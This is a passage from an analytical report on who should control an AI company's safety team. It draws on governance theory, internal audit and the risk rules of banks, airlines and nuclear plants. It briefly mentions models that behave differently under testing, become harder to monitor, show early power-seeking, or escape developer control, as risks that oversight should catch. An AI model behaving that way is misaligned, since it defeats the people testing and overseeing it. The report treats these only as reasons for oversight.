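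Directors who understand little also have an alternative to accepting the proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would be harmful, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules those projects out. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence. A board could use its veto over releases this way, with outside experts checking management's evidence.

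Directors' lack of knowledge is a stronger argument against a board that rules on every release than against one that has a say in who does the safety work, even though boards more readily claim power over releases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time the superior spends investigating and the more readily it accepts the subordinate's proposal. In a memo quoted by PYMNTS in July 2026, OpenAI's Mark Chen wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly". At that pace, directors will struggle to keep up with decisions about individual releases. Decisions about structure come up less often and can usually wait for the next board meeting. Directors also need much less technical knowledge to judge whether a head of research should be able to dismiss the head of safety.

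These arguments are all theoretical. Aghion and Tirole acknowledged that systematic evidence on real authority was hard to find, because it is difficult to measure who actually controls a decision.

### What a chief executive tells a strict board

A chief executive may also respond to closer scrutiny by saying less. Adams and Ferreira (2003), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a company facing an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new market. The chief executive knows things about the company that would improve the directors' advice, and better advice would raise the value of the chief executive's shares. But the same information helps the directors judge the chief executive's ability. A chief executive whose job is secure has nothing to gain from a more accurate judgement and could lose the job because of it. If the board monitors closely enough, the chief executive withholds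 the information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that directors sometimes do better by committing in advance to monitor less.

At an AI company, a chief executive might not mention a model's strange behaviour in training if the directors were likely to treat it as a sign of bad management. Adams and Ferreira offer some data consistent with their theory, but they relied on indirect measures of monitoring, such as the share of outsiders on the board, and did not observe what chief executives told their directors.

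Going easier on the chief executive is only one remedy. Adams and Ferreira point out that the conflict also disappears if one board advises and another monitors, as in countries with two-tier boards, because the chief executive can then be open with the advisers without informing the monitors. Their model also leaves out other sources of inside information, which matter a great deal for safety. In the model, directors depend on the chief executive for this information, but in an AI company the head of safety and the testers know about the strange behaviour too. If the head of safety speaks to the directors regularly, a chief executive who says nothing risks being found out, and may prefer to tell them first. But the chief executive could also react by telling the head of safety less, so these regular conversations don't guarantee openness.

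Without any such line, a board would have trouble even judging its chief executive, because it cannot judge that person on safety if everything it knows about safety comes from them. Carver's followers have tried to deal with this through rules. At Oakland Community College, which uses his model, the chief executive must give the board evidence of compliance with its policies, report any actual or expected breach regardless of the reporting schedule, and tell the board about changes in executive personnel. An AI company's board could copy these rules, and it would then at least hear that the head of safety had left. But reporting a breach would embarrass the chief executive, who is the one required to report it. Directors therefore need some way to check, whether through outside auditors or through employees who can speak to them without the chief executive's permission.

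A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows what directors might have to check. In an open letter written after their dismissal and addressed to the Safety and Security Committee among others, Korbak and colleagues said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Balesni wrote separately that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public cannot tell from these accounts who is right, and neither could a committee that heard only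 from management. The committee would have to question the researchers and read the investigators' evidence for itself.

### Two masters

If the head of safety takes instructions from both the chief executive and a board committee, the two may disagree. The head of safety might ask the chief executive for more computing power, be refused, and then get it from the committee by describing the refusal as reckless. The chief executive would then have lost control of part of the budget, and the committee would have heard only one side of a dispute about money. Aghion and Tirole write that when several superiors decide together, a subordinate may be able to "play" them against each other to get the result the subordinate wants.

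But they add that the outcome depends on the rules. If each superior can veto a proposal, disagreement between them makes a veto more likely. It may also give each a stronger reason to find out the facts instead of relying on the other. In a sales department, both effects would mostly cause delay, but a company may need some delay and a second look at the facts before it releases a dangerous model or dismisses the person who warned against releasing it.

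The problem is also much smaller if the head of safety informs the board without taking orders from it. The head can speak privately with directors each month while still taking instructions only from the chief executive. The problem is also smaller if the board must merely consent to the head's dismissal, because that power applies only when someone tries to remove the head. Under arrangement 4, trouble is most likely if the board gives the orders while the chief executive still controls pay, promotion and computing power, because the safety staff would then have to please both every week.

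### Keeping safety staff close to the models

The remaining argument is that safety researchers have more influence when they work with engineers throughout development. Engineers make many of the choices that make a model safe or dangerous before anyone tests the finished version. They choose the training data, decide which behaviour training will reward, and may make the model's written reasoning easier or harder for people to follow. A safety researcher who is present for these decisions can ask for a change while it is still easy to make. A separate team that receives the model a few weeks before launch can mostly just approve it, object to it or ask for extra filters, and each objection delays the company. If the two groups meet only when there is bad news, the engineers may also start to tell the safety staff less.

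Chen gave a version of this argument when OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, citing faster training and harder coordination. Some safety work does need this closeness to research. Korbak could hardly have investigated why a new class of models had become harder to monitor without knowing how the company trained them. But Chen's memo, as PYMNTS reported it, contains no evidence that integrated teams catch more dangers than separate ones.

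Fama and Jensen's theory is also a problem for integration. Its central rule is that the people who propose and carry out a decision should not be the only ones who approve and check it, and they cite the auditors' principle that whoever sends out the bills should not record the payments. A head of research who also runs safety proposes the next model, builds it and supervises the people who test it. A company could avoid this by putting the engineers who build safeguards in the research department and keeping the testers who advise on release outside it. The testers would then know somewhat less about each model, and the company would have to make sure they got access early enough.

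The argument for integration does not settle who should choose the structure, since a board could order integration and a chief executive could prefer separation. It supports leaving the choice to the chief executive only if directors are more likely to choose badly. They may be, since they do not see the daily friction between teams. The chief executive does see it, but bears little of the harm that a missed danger could do to people outside the company. Governance theory was slow to consider that kind of harm. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists the problems with which the theory began: managers who enrich themselves, make too little effort, spend money on perks or expand the company too far. In each case, managers gain at shareholders' expense. If a chief executive releases a dangerous model too early, managers and shareholders may both gain for years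 while other people carry the risk.

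## Why might safety at an AI company be an exception?

A board can usually leave structure to the chief executive because it can judge the results later and dismiss the chief executive if they are bad. People who want an exception for AI safety argue that the results could include a disaster for people outside the company, and that a board that waits for them may act too late. They conclude that directors need some power over safety work before anything goes wrong.

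### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the chief executive's incentive to release models quickly. A company that releases a model before its competitors can win customers and investors, and its chief executive gets much of the credit. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, made a similar point about whole companies in a radio interview. She described the leading developers as "locked in a race" and asked whether the public could trust them when a competitor is close behind (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026).

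Written promises do not remove this pressure. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments at the time to pause if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. But a pause would cost a developer so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

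Companies sometimes resist the pressure to hurry. OpenAI delayed its newest model in September 2026 over safety concerns, which Toner called a good decision. Haste can also hurt the company. Schuett recalls that Alphabet's share price fell 9%, or $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But OpenAI acted after reports that its agents were behaving in unexpected ways, and anyone could see Bard's mistakes. The temptation to hurry is probably strongest when a danger is uncertain and customers cannot see it.

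Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The average harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so their average loss is at most $1 billion, and they come out at least $1 billion ahead on average. A chief executive who served them faithfully would release the model. The problem shrinks if the company can afford to pay for the harm and the victims can make it pay.

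Some harm also cannot be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. But Schuett points out that a developer cannot take back the weights once it publishes them, and thieves might copy them before a release. Judging the chief executive at the end of the year would not help in either case.

Toner herself is wary of overstating this point. On The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026, she criticised people in AI safety who call certain capabilities too dangerous and want action before they spread, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She thought they underestimated society's ability to adapt. She said hundreds of thousands of Americans have the training to make biological weapons, yet there are few attacks, partly because the materials are hard to get. If she is right, some dangers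 leave time for correction. The premise that mistakes can't be corrected in time is more secure for stolen or published weights, and for a model that escapes its developers' control.

The risk of irreversible harm is a better reason to let the board stop a release or a training run than to let it decide how the safety team is structured. Structure still matters indirectly, because a veto is of little use if the safety team lacks the staff to find a danger or the freedom to report it.

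Dismissing the chief executive is too drastic to be the board's only remedy. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within days and Toner left the board. Directors who expect a fight like that will tolerate a lot first, including a safety team that slowly loses its staff. A right to veto decisions such as removing the head of safety lets them intervene without dismissing the chief executive.

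A board's power to block the dismissal of a head of safety depends partly on its power to dismiss the chief executive. If employees and investors would side with the chief executive in a fight over his own job, directors may also hesitate to stop him from dismissing the head of safety. Refusing consent is still easier than dismissing a chief executive, because the head of safety stays in the post unless the chief executive escalates the dispute.

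Finally, bad news may not reach the directors. Schuett says that executives might tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Toner says that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she took this as a sign of how fast companies make decisions under competitive pressure. A board can therefore miss important news even if nobody tries to hide it. She also said that the board did not get the information it needed to do its job, but this is one side's account of a bitter dispute.

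Even if every step of the argument is right, directors could respond to these problems through arrangement 3, which would give them a direct source of information about safety, a right to refuse certain changes, and perhaps a veto over releases. The argument therefore does not show that they should draw the organisation chart themselves, as they would under arrangement 4.

### Three lines of defence

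The internal auditors' reporting line to the board is part of the three lines of defence, a scheme many companies use to divide responsibility for risk among three groups. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could use it.

The first line is the people who make the product and also manage its risks. At an AI company these are the research leads and product managers, and ultimately the executive in charge of research or technology. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance lawyers, who help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in operations and checks the work of the other two. The first two lines are part of management, while internal audit reports directly to the board.

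The board then hears about risk from two sources. A chief risk officer might report that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The head of internal audit would tell the directors how far to trust that conclusion, and might warn them that the testers had only two days with the finished model.

A safety organisation does not fit neatly into one line. Staff who train a model to refuse dangerous requests help make the product, which is first-line work. Staff who test the model and advise on its release are closer to the second line. Schuett sorts lawyers by whether they make decisions or only support the people who do, and a company could sort its safety staff the same way. But he is reluctant to give second-line duties to existing technical safety and ethics teams, and observes that they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

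If a company puts its release testers under the head of research, it places second-line work under a first-line executive. The scheme gives directors a reason to question that move, but much less reason to take decisions about structure away from the chief executive, who is in charge of both lines.

The scheme spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that AI research labs or large technology companies used it, although the large technology companies had internal auditors.

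Popularity is weak evidence that the scheme works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports criticisms that resemble the worries about AI companies. First-line staff have often had incentives to put profit ahead of safety. Second-line staff may work so closely with them that they adopt the same attitudes, or may lack the skill to challenge them. Second-line staff also may not realise that they see only what first-line staff choose to show them. A head of safety with a direct line to the board could therefore pass on incomplete information.

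### What makes an auditor independent

An internal auditor's independence depends on who appoints the head of audit, who sets their pay and who can remove them. A head of audit who reports to the directors but receives a bonus from the chief executive has a reason to soften the reports. A chief executive who appoints the head of audit can choose somebody agreeable. The power to remove the head of audit matters most after an unwelcome finding, because whoever holds it can stop them from pressing the point.

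The auditors' budget and access matter as well. Campos and colleagues give internal audit a mandate to investigate any process in the organisation, but a team of two could investigate only a few. Schuett describes the function as organisationally independent of senior management without saying who appoints, pays and removes its head. A company that adopted his proposal would still have to decide this, and the board would need at least the power of removal for the function to have much independence in practice.

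The same reasoning applies to a head of safety, except that auditors only check other people's work, while a head of safety may run the teams that build the safeguards. If the board controls that person's job, it takes on some responsibility for the safeguards too.

### Schuett's proposal and its limits

Schuett wants AI developers' internal auditors to examine how the company decides what to test for, since it will not find dangers it never looks for. They would attend discussions of the test results, because the people who build a model often test it during training and may play down what they find. They would also interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only formally.

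The auditors could also hear from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which could take the matter to the directors without sensitive details leaving the company.

The proposal lets the chief executive decide how to organise safety work. If the chief executive moved the safety team into research and the team's testing got worse, the auditors would tell the board, which could then press for a remedy. A company could adopt this proposal under arrangement 2, so directors who accept only the premise about filtered news could go no further than this.

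Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods. Correcting them could have taken further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company too. But according to OpenAI's Mark Chen, release cycles have since become much shorter. A delay of the same length would therefore hurt a company more now, and its executives would probably resist it harder.

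Senior managers can also capture the auditors through informal influence. Schuett's answer is to add outside auditors and independent red teams. But as he acknowledged in the earlier paper, they may lack context, the company may keep sensitive research from them, and they usually see only one moment in a project.

The third limit is a shortage of people who know both auditing and frontier AI. Auditors also have no established method for examining these companies. Schuett suggests hiring from both professions and training each group in the other's work. An auditor with modest technical knowledge can still confirm that a required test took place and that nobody altered the result, but may not notice that the test was too easy.

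Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. The evidence he cites is thin and comes from other industries. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. These perceptions do not show that audited units had fewer accidents.

### The board's role in the 2025 framework

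Campos and colleagues give the board a larger place in their risk management framework. They argue that only the board oversees senior managers' decisions, and that it has the specific task of considering the longer term. Without the board, managers can focus on short-term performance and ignore risks. A central risk team would prepare information for senior management and the board, and auditors would check the whole process. They warn that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks.

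This is oversight rather than direction, because senior managers still decide whether to go ahead with a model. The framework doesn't require the board to set the safety team's tasks or choose its place in the company.

The weakest part of the case for an exception is the claim that directors take a longer view than executives. Directors answer to shareholders, who may be as impatient as any executive. A director whose pay does not depend on a launch has less reason to hurry, but may still not take a longer view.

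### Would directors judge any better?

Directors may share the chief executive's commercial motive. In the example of the $100 billion company, shareholders gained from the dangerous release, and shareholders elect the board. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss a separate panel that promotes ethical conduct and often only advises. They expect such a panel to find it harder to reduce risk if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige, because it usually cannot force them to act. A head of safety with a direct line to directors who are uninterested in safety would have the same trouble.

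Supporters of board powers can reply that directors do not need to be selfless to restrain a chief executive who takes more risk than shareholders would want. A chief executive may, for example, want to launch for reasons of personal standing that the directors do not share. But this reply fails when shareholders gain from the risk. The company then needs directors who are allowed to give other people's interests real weight, as at a public benefit corporation, or whose duty is to a mission, as at a nonprofit parent. Adding a safety committee to an ordinary board would not change the board's incentives.

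Directors would need less technical knowledge to use these powers than to run the safety team, so their lack of it is a smaller obstacle. They would still need independent experts to judge whether a disputed danger was real.

Some directors also owe their seats to the person they are supposed to check. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that Toner has accused Altman of lying to other directors to try to push her off OpenAI's board. A law firm's review cleared Altman and found that the board had not needed to dismiss him. The news site The Decoder reported that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, objected that OpenAI had not shared the report inside or outside the company. Outsiders therefore cannot check the review's reasoning.

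A company can reduce this dependence by letting its independent directors choose new ones. Formal independence has limits, as the retired executive on Blue Bell's board showed. A safety committee has little real power if the chief executive can remove a director who asks too many questions.

### False reassurance

A weak committee may be worse than none if other people become less careful because it exists. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams that rely on an ethics board might assess risks less thoroughly themselves, especially if the board can do only a quick check. Schuett also quotes a similar complaint from critics of the three lines of defence, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

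The public may relax too. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board for three years. In 2022 it announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Google shut down an outside advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, because of objections to some of the members. Neither body was a committee of directors with legal duties and votes, so these cases mainly show how easily a company can ignore or abolish a panel that only advises.

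Members of Axon's AI ethics board alerted the public by resigning. Directors can resign too, but that removes the people most willing to object from the board. A committee is less likely to mislead anyone if the company publishes what the committee can decide, what information it receives and how often it has said no.

### Rules from outside the company

When a business endangers outsiders, governments usually respond with regulation or liability, and these may suit the problem better than a change to the board. Campos and colleagues themselves want regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, through a democratic process. The American aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Schuett also thinks governments will eventually have to regulate frontier AI, because developers should not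 "grade their own homework".

Toner's recent remarks support outside checks at least as much as stronger boards. According to Infobae, she told The Verge's podcast that people are in serious trouble if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures and more people with more perspectives involved. This is an argument against relying on a chief executive's character, and adding a few directors with new powers would only partly address it. Speaking to SRF, she called on companies to disclose their decisions and risks and to let independent testers verify their claims.

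Others put more weight on liability. According to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru wants companies to answer for harm under existing laws and sees a "ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape new rules in their own favour. Liability can work well for frequent harms that a company can afford to pay for, but less well for the trillion-dollar disaster in the earlier example, because the company would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone.

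An outside body can also have problems with independence. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. A Lawfare podcast compared it with FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, and discussed whether industry funding would weaken public trust. A standards body that depends on developers for money has the same kind of problem as a director who depends on the chief executive for a board seat.

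Supporters of board powers can also support regulation. New rules take time, and inspectors need honest information from inside the company, which independent auditors and a protected head of safety could supply. Regulators can require these arrangements, as they do with risk officers at banks. But if an outside authority can inspect a model and stop its release, the board's veto becomes less important.

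### What is special to AI

Most of the argument applies to any hazardous business. At a chemical company, too, managers face deadlines, neighbours bear part of the risk, and directors may hear too little about safety.

| Premise | In any hazardous business | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive gains from speed | Deadlines and costs compete with safety | A race to build a technology that developers regard as inevitable |
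| Outsiders bear much of the harm | An accident can injure neighbours or customers | Misuse of one model can cause harm in many countries at once |
| Some harm is irreversible | Deaths and some contamination are permanent | Nobody can recall copied weights |
| Dismissal is too blunt | Replacing a chief executive is disruptive | Little |
| Bad news gets lost on the way up | Managers prefer to report success | A model might behave differently when people test it |

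A larger difference is that no one knows much about how to make AI safe. Toner told WBOI that there is no settled science for developing AI safely and that companies are improvising. An airline's directors can ask whether mechanics followed an established procedure, but an AI company may have no accepted procedure to follow, which leaves its directors with less to judge the chief executive by. Independent experts would help, but their advice is also less reliable when so little is known.

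Campos and colleagues note that an AI model can already be dangerous during training, whereas an aircraft's safety risks begin when it starts to fly. According to Infobae, OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI in more and more stages of building their next models and say this speeds up the work, though many people outside the companies doubt it. If the companies are right, more of the risk will arise inside them before directors have a release to veto. Directors would then depend more on the people who watch the models during development, and on whether those people can tell them what they see.

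## How do banks, airlines and nuclear plants divide the work?

Lawmakers and regulators in several industries have decided who controls the people who check others' work. American law puts a listed company's outside auditor under its directors. It makes one executive at an airline accountable for safety and requires that person to control the money and the staff. Banks fall between these two arrangements. The main American rule on quality checks at nuclear plants does not give the board a role.

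### The outside auditor

An outside auditor is an accounting firm that checks a company's published accounts. If executives choose the firm and set its fee, the firm has a reason not to upset them. After a series of corporate scandals, Congress took both decisions away from executives in section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Simpson Thacher explains that the section bars exchanges from listing the shares of any company that does not comply.

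The power went to the board's audit committee, whose members must all be independent. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, the committee must be "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, retention and oversight" of the auditor's work. The auditor reports directly to the committee. The SEC, the American securities regulator, also requires the committee to have a procedure for handling complaints about the company's accounting, the authority to hire its own advisers, and funding to pay them and the auditor.

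The law requires arrangement 4 for this one function, since the directors themselves must choose, pay and supervise the checker. In FindLaw's *Counseling The Audit Committee*, a lawyer named Poss says that no earlier American law had given directors "direct management responsibility". He also compares the result to hot potato, with auditors, directors and executives passing problems to one another. So even a rule this clear may blur responsibility. The requirement has lasted nonetheless, and newly listed companies get at most a year to make their audit committees fully independent.

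Section 301 puts directors in charge of the firm that audits the accounts, but the accounting department that prepares them still works for the chief financial officer. An AI developer that copied this division would have its directors hire an outside firm to test models and would leave its own safety organisation under the chief executive. Part-time directors could manage that, since choosing a testing firm is an occasional decision. But testers of frontier models don't have standards as detailed as the accounting standards auditors use, so directors might not know which firm to believe if two competent ones disagreed.

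### The bank's chief risk officer

A chief risk officer works inside the bank all year, as a head of safety does at an AI company. Since 2014, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has required large banking groups to have a chief risk officer. The legal authority for this requirement comes largely from the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2007–2008 financial crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*.

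Section 252.33 of that regulation, the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), requires the board to have a risk committee that deals only with risk, meets at least quarterly and keeps full records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chair cannot have worked for the bank in the previous three years or belong to the immediate family of a recent executive. The chief risk officer oversees the limits on how much risk the bank takes, and must report "directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

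Section 252.33 does not specify who appoints the chief risk officer or who can remove them. The bank must have ways of keeping its risk managers independent, so dismissing the officer for bringing bad news would be hard to defend. But the section does not require the chief executive to get the committee's consent before dismissing the officer, though other rules may require it at a particular bank. The regulation therefore contains only part of arrangement 3, because it gives the officer a direct line to the board but does not give the board control over the officer's job.

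The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, goes further. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010 and gave more attention to directors' oversight of risk. Under the current text, *Corporate governance* (2026), the board or its risk committee should approve the "appointment, dismissal and other changes" to the chief risk officer's post, as well as the officer's pay and budget. A bank that removes its chief risk officer should announce this and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The officer should be able to meet directors without executives present and should not hold another senior executive post.

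This nearly matches arrangement 3, but the principles are guidelines that each country applies as it sees fit. In Britain, the FCA, a financial regulator, similarly advises banks not to remove the chief risk officer "without the approval of the firm's governing body". The 2026 edition of the Basel text is part of a consolidation of older guidelines in which the Basel Committee avoided changing existing policies.

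Basel is less clear about structure in general. The board "should establish and be satisfied with" the bank's organisational structure, including the main responsibilities of the people who run risk management. Senior management "should establish a management structure" that makes staff accountable. The most natural reading is that directors decide the main posts and reporting lines, and executives organise everything below them. At an AI company, directors would then decide whether the head of safety reports to the head of research, and executives would decide how many testing teams there should be.

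American supervisors have tried to separate the work of boards more sharply from that of senior managers. The Federal Reserve (2017) proposed guidance that would "better distinguish" the two, and issued the final version, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, in February 2021. It leaves out "most daily and operational decisions" because those typically belong to management. Directors approve the bank's strategy and decide how much risk it should take, tell executives what information the board needs, and judge the executives' performance.

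An effective board risk committee also talks directly with the chief risk officer and checks whether the risk function has an appropriate budget and enough staff. The board steps in if business units put undue pressure on risk managers or if decisions ignore their views. Directors may seek information from employees well below the chief executive. The board approves financial targets for the chief executive and the heads of business lines, but only non-financial ones for the chief risk officer. An AI company could likewise judge its head of research partly on launches, but never judge its head of safety on them.

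The guidance falls between arrangements 2 and 3, because directors oversee the function's resources and have direct access to its head, but need not approve that person's removal. Its examples of good practice are not binding, but according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, examiners use them when they rate a large bank's governance.

Since then, regulators' changes and proposals have concerned which banks must follow such rules more than what the rules require. The Federal Reserve amended section 252.33 in 2019, and it now applies to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. In December 2025 the OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its own stricter risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October 2026 that the Fed would consider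 updating its size thresholds too, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Her reason, as reported in Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), is that fixed thresholds can stop reflecting the policy judgements behind them.

Banking probably has the closest equivalent to the people who test AI models and advise on release. A large bank's failure can damage the wider economy, and the Basel Committee puts depositors' interests ahead of shareholders', particularly at retail banks. A chief risk officer, like a head of safety, is an insider who sometimes has to object to a profitable plan.

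The bank model fits less well for staff who build safeguards. Under the Basel principles, a chief risk officer should not run a business line, so a developer that followed them closely would have to put those staff under someone other than the protected head of safety. Banks can also estimate future losses from long records of bad loans, while an AI developer may have to judge a danger that has never caused harm.

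An AI company could easily adopt one piece of the Basel Committee's advice on blocking decisions. Some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves loans, and an officer who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticise it later. Some banks therefore give the officer a veto but no vote in favour. An AI company could let its head of safety block a release but never ask them to approve one. The head of safety could then report a problem after launch without having to admit a mistake.

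Two other parts of the Basel text are relevant to the disputes at OpenAI. The board should take responsibility for protecting employees who raise concerns from reprisals, and should approve who investigates those concerns and how. Under that standard, directors could not simply accept management's account of why it had dismissed three safety researchers. A parent company's board is responsible for clear governance across the group, but should respect the legal duties of each subsidiary's board. A nonprofit parent's safety committee would therefore need to settle in advance which decisions are its to make.

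### The airline's accountable executive

Part 5 of the US federal aviation regulations requires each airline to have a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, judging their seriousness and checking that precautions work. Each airline must also name a single "accountable executive". According to LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*, this person is "the final authority over operations", controls the money and staff needed for those operations, and retains "ultimate responsibility for the safety performance" of them.

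The accountable executive may hold other jobs, so a chief executive who answers for profit can also answer for safety. This resembles arrangement 1, since the provision gives the board no part in organising safety work. It also fits John Carver's view that whoever answers for the results should control the means. The accountable executive cannot blame someone else for a shortage of mechanics or safety staff, because the rule gives that person control of both the budget and hiring.

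Bowman also complained that the many committees in the Federal Reserve's own bank supervision had become "a source for plausible deniability" and discouraged examiners from acting promptly, The Standard reported. A board's safety committee could give executives a similar excuse if it was unclear which decisions the committee was responsible for.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires managers to advise the accountable executive on how well the safety system is performing. Its rules, amended in 2024, also require the company to specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. A middle manager without that authority cannot accept a risk just to keep a flight on schedule. An AI company could adopt the same rule by listing who may accept a failed safety test and how serious the danger must be before the decision goes to someone more senior.

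The FAA first issued the rule in 2015 as *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*. Congress had ordered it in 2010, after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo and killed fifty people. The FAA wanted companies to look for hazards across the whole organisation. In 2024 it extended the rule from scheduled airlines to other operators and some manufacturers. Congress had called for rules on manufacturers in a 2020 law that followed the 737 MAX crashes, and eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* lists that law among the legal bases for Part 5.

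This rule now applies to Boeing too. It requires an executive who answers for safety, which does not conflict with the shareholder settlement's requirement for a safety officer who reports to a board committee.

An AI developer could easily name an accountable executive, since its chief executive already controls the money and the staff, but it could not create an outside authority like the FAA. An airline needs the FAA's certificate to operate, and the agency can ground a type of aircraft, as it did with the 737 MAX in March 2019. Airlines also make similar flights every day, so they can learn from small faults before one causes a crash. A new AI model may be dangerous in a way that earlier models were not. Concentrating power in one executive is riskier when there is less outside control and less experience to learn from.

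### Quality assurance at a nuclear plant

The nuclear rule deals less with whom quality assurance staff report to than with whether they can do their job. Appendix B to part 50 of the American nuclear regulations requires a quality assurance programme for the design, construction and operation of the equipment that prevents or limits accidents. Quality assurance staff check that others have done safety-related work correctly, for instance by inspecting it and auditing the records. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the appendix in 1970 to reduce the risk that faulty work would endanger the public.

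The appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in August 2026, requires these staff to have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to "a management level" that gives them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". That level could be a plant's site director or an executive at headquarters, and need not be the board.

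Formally this is arrangement 1, because management decides the structure. But the regulator limits management's choices, much as a board would under arrangement 3. A utility could put quality inspectors in the same division as construction crews if the person above both groups protected the inspectors from schedule pressure, but it could not put them under a foreman whose job depended on meeting a deadline.

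This part of the appendix has changed little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2009) quoted the same passage in slides from August 2009. In March 2026, it issued separate rules for new reactors, which also require operators to follow Appendix B (CustomsMobile, *Quality assurance*, 2026).

Appendix B would suit an AI developer's release testers well, since much of their work is checking whether a model meets requirements set in advance. It is less useful for researchers looking for unknown dangers, because nobody has yet written requirements for those. Someone must also decide whether the checkers' independence is "sufficient". At a nuclear plant, the regulator's inspectors can disagree with management about this. If an AI company adopted the same wording voluntarily, its chief executive would decide whether the safety team was independent enough of the chief executive's own launch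 dates, unless the directors took on that job.

This passage does not expressly give quality assurance staff the power to stop work. Separately, a reactor's operating licence requires the operator to shut the reactor down, or follow a remedy set out in advance, if the plant breaches certain limits. The operator needs the regulator's approval to change those limits. An AI developer's safety framework has a similar purpose, but the company usually writes its own limits and can change them.

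### Moving the safety team under each rule

If each of these rules applied to an AI company, with the head of safety in place of the chief risk officer or the quality assurance staff, the differences between them would matter when the chief executive wanted to put the safety team under the head of research.

The two banking rules would prevent the move. Under Regulation YY, the head of safety would have to report directly to the chief executive as well as to the board committee, and so could not report through the head of research. Under the Basel principles, the head of research could not take over the role.

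The aviation rule would let the accountable executive make the move without asking the board. Under the nuclear rule, the move would depend on whether the head of research could protect the testers from pressure to meet launch dates. That would be hard for someone whose own success depended on launching models. Section 301 would not affect the move, but the directors would still have an outside firm whose findings the head of research could not control.

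None of these rules requires the board to vote on individual loans, flights or reactor start-ups. Any special powers they give directors mostly concern who does the checking and whether the checkers can speak freely. OpenAI's 2023 guidelines instead gave the board a veto over releases but no say in who ran the testing team.

| Rule and checker | Appoints | Removes | Receives reports | Can stop work |
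|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301: outside auditor | Audit committee | Audit committee | Audit committee | Auditor can refuse to approve the accounts but cannot stop the business |
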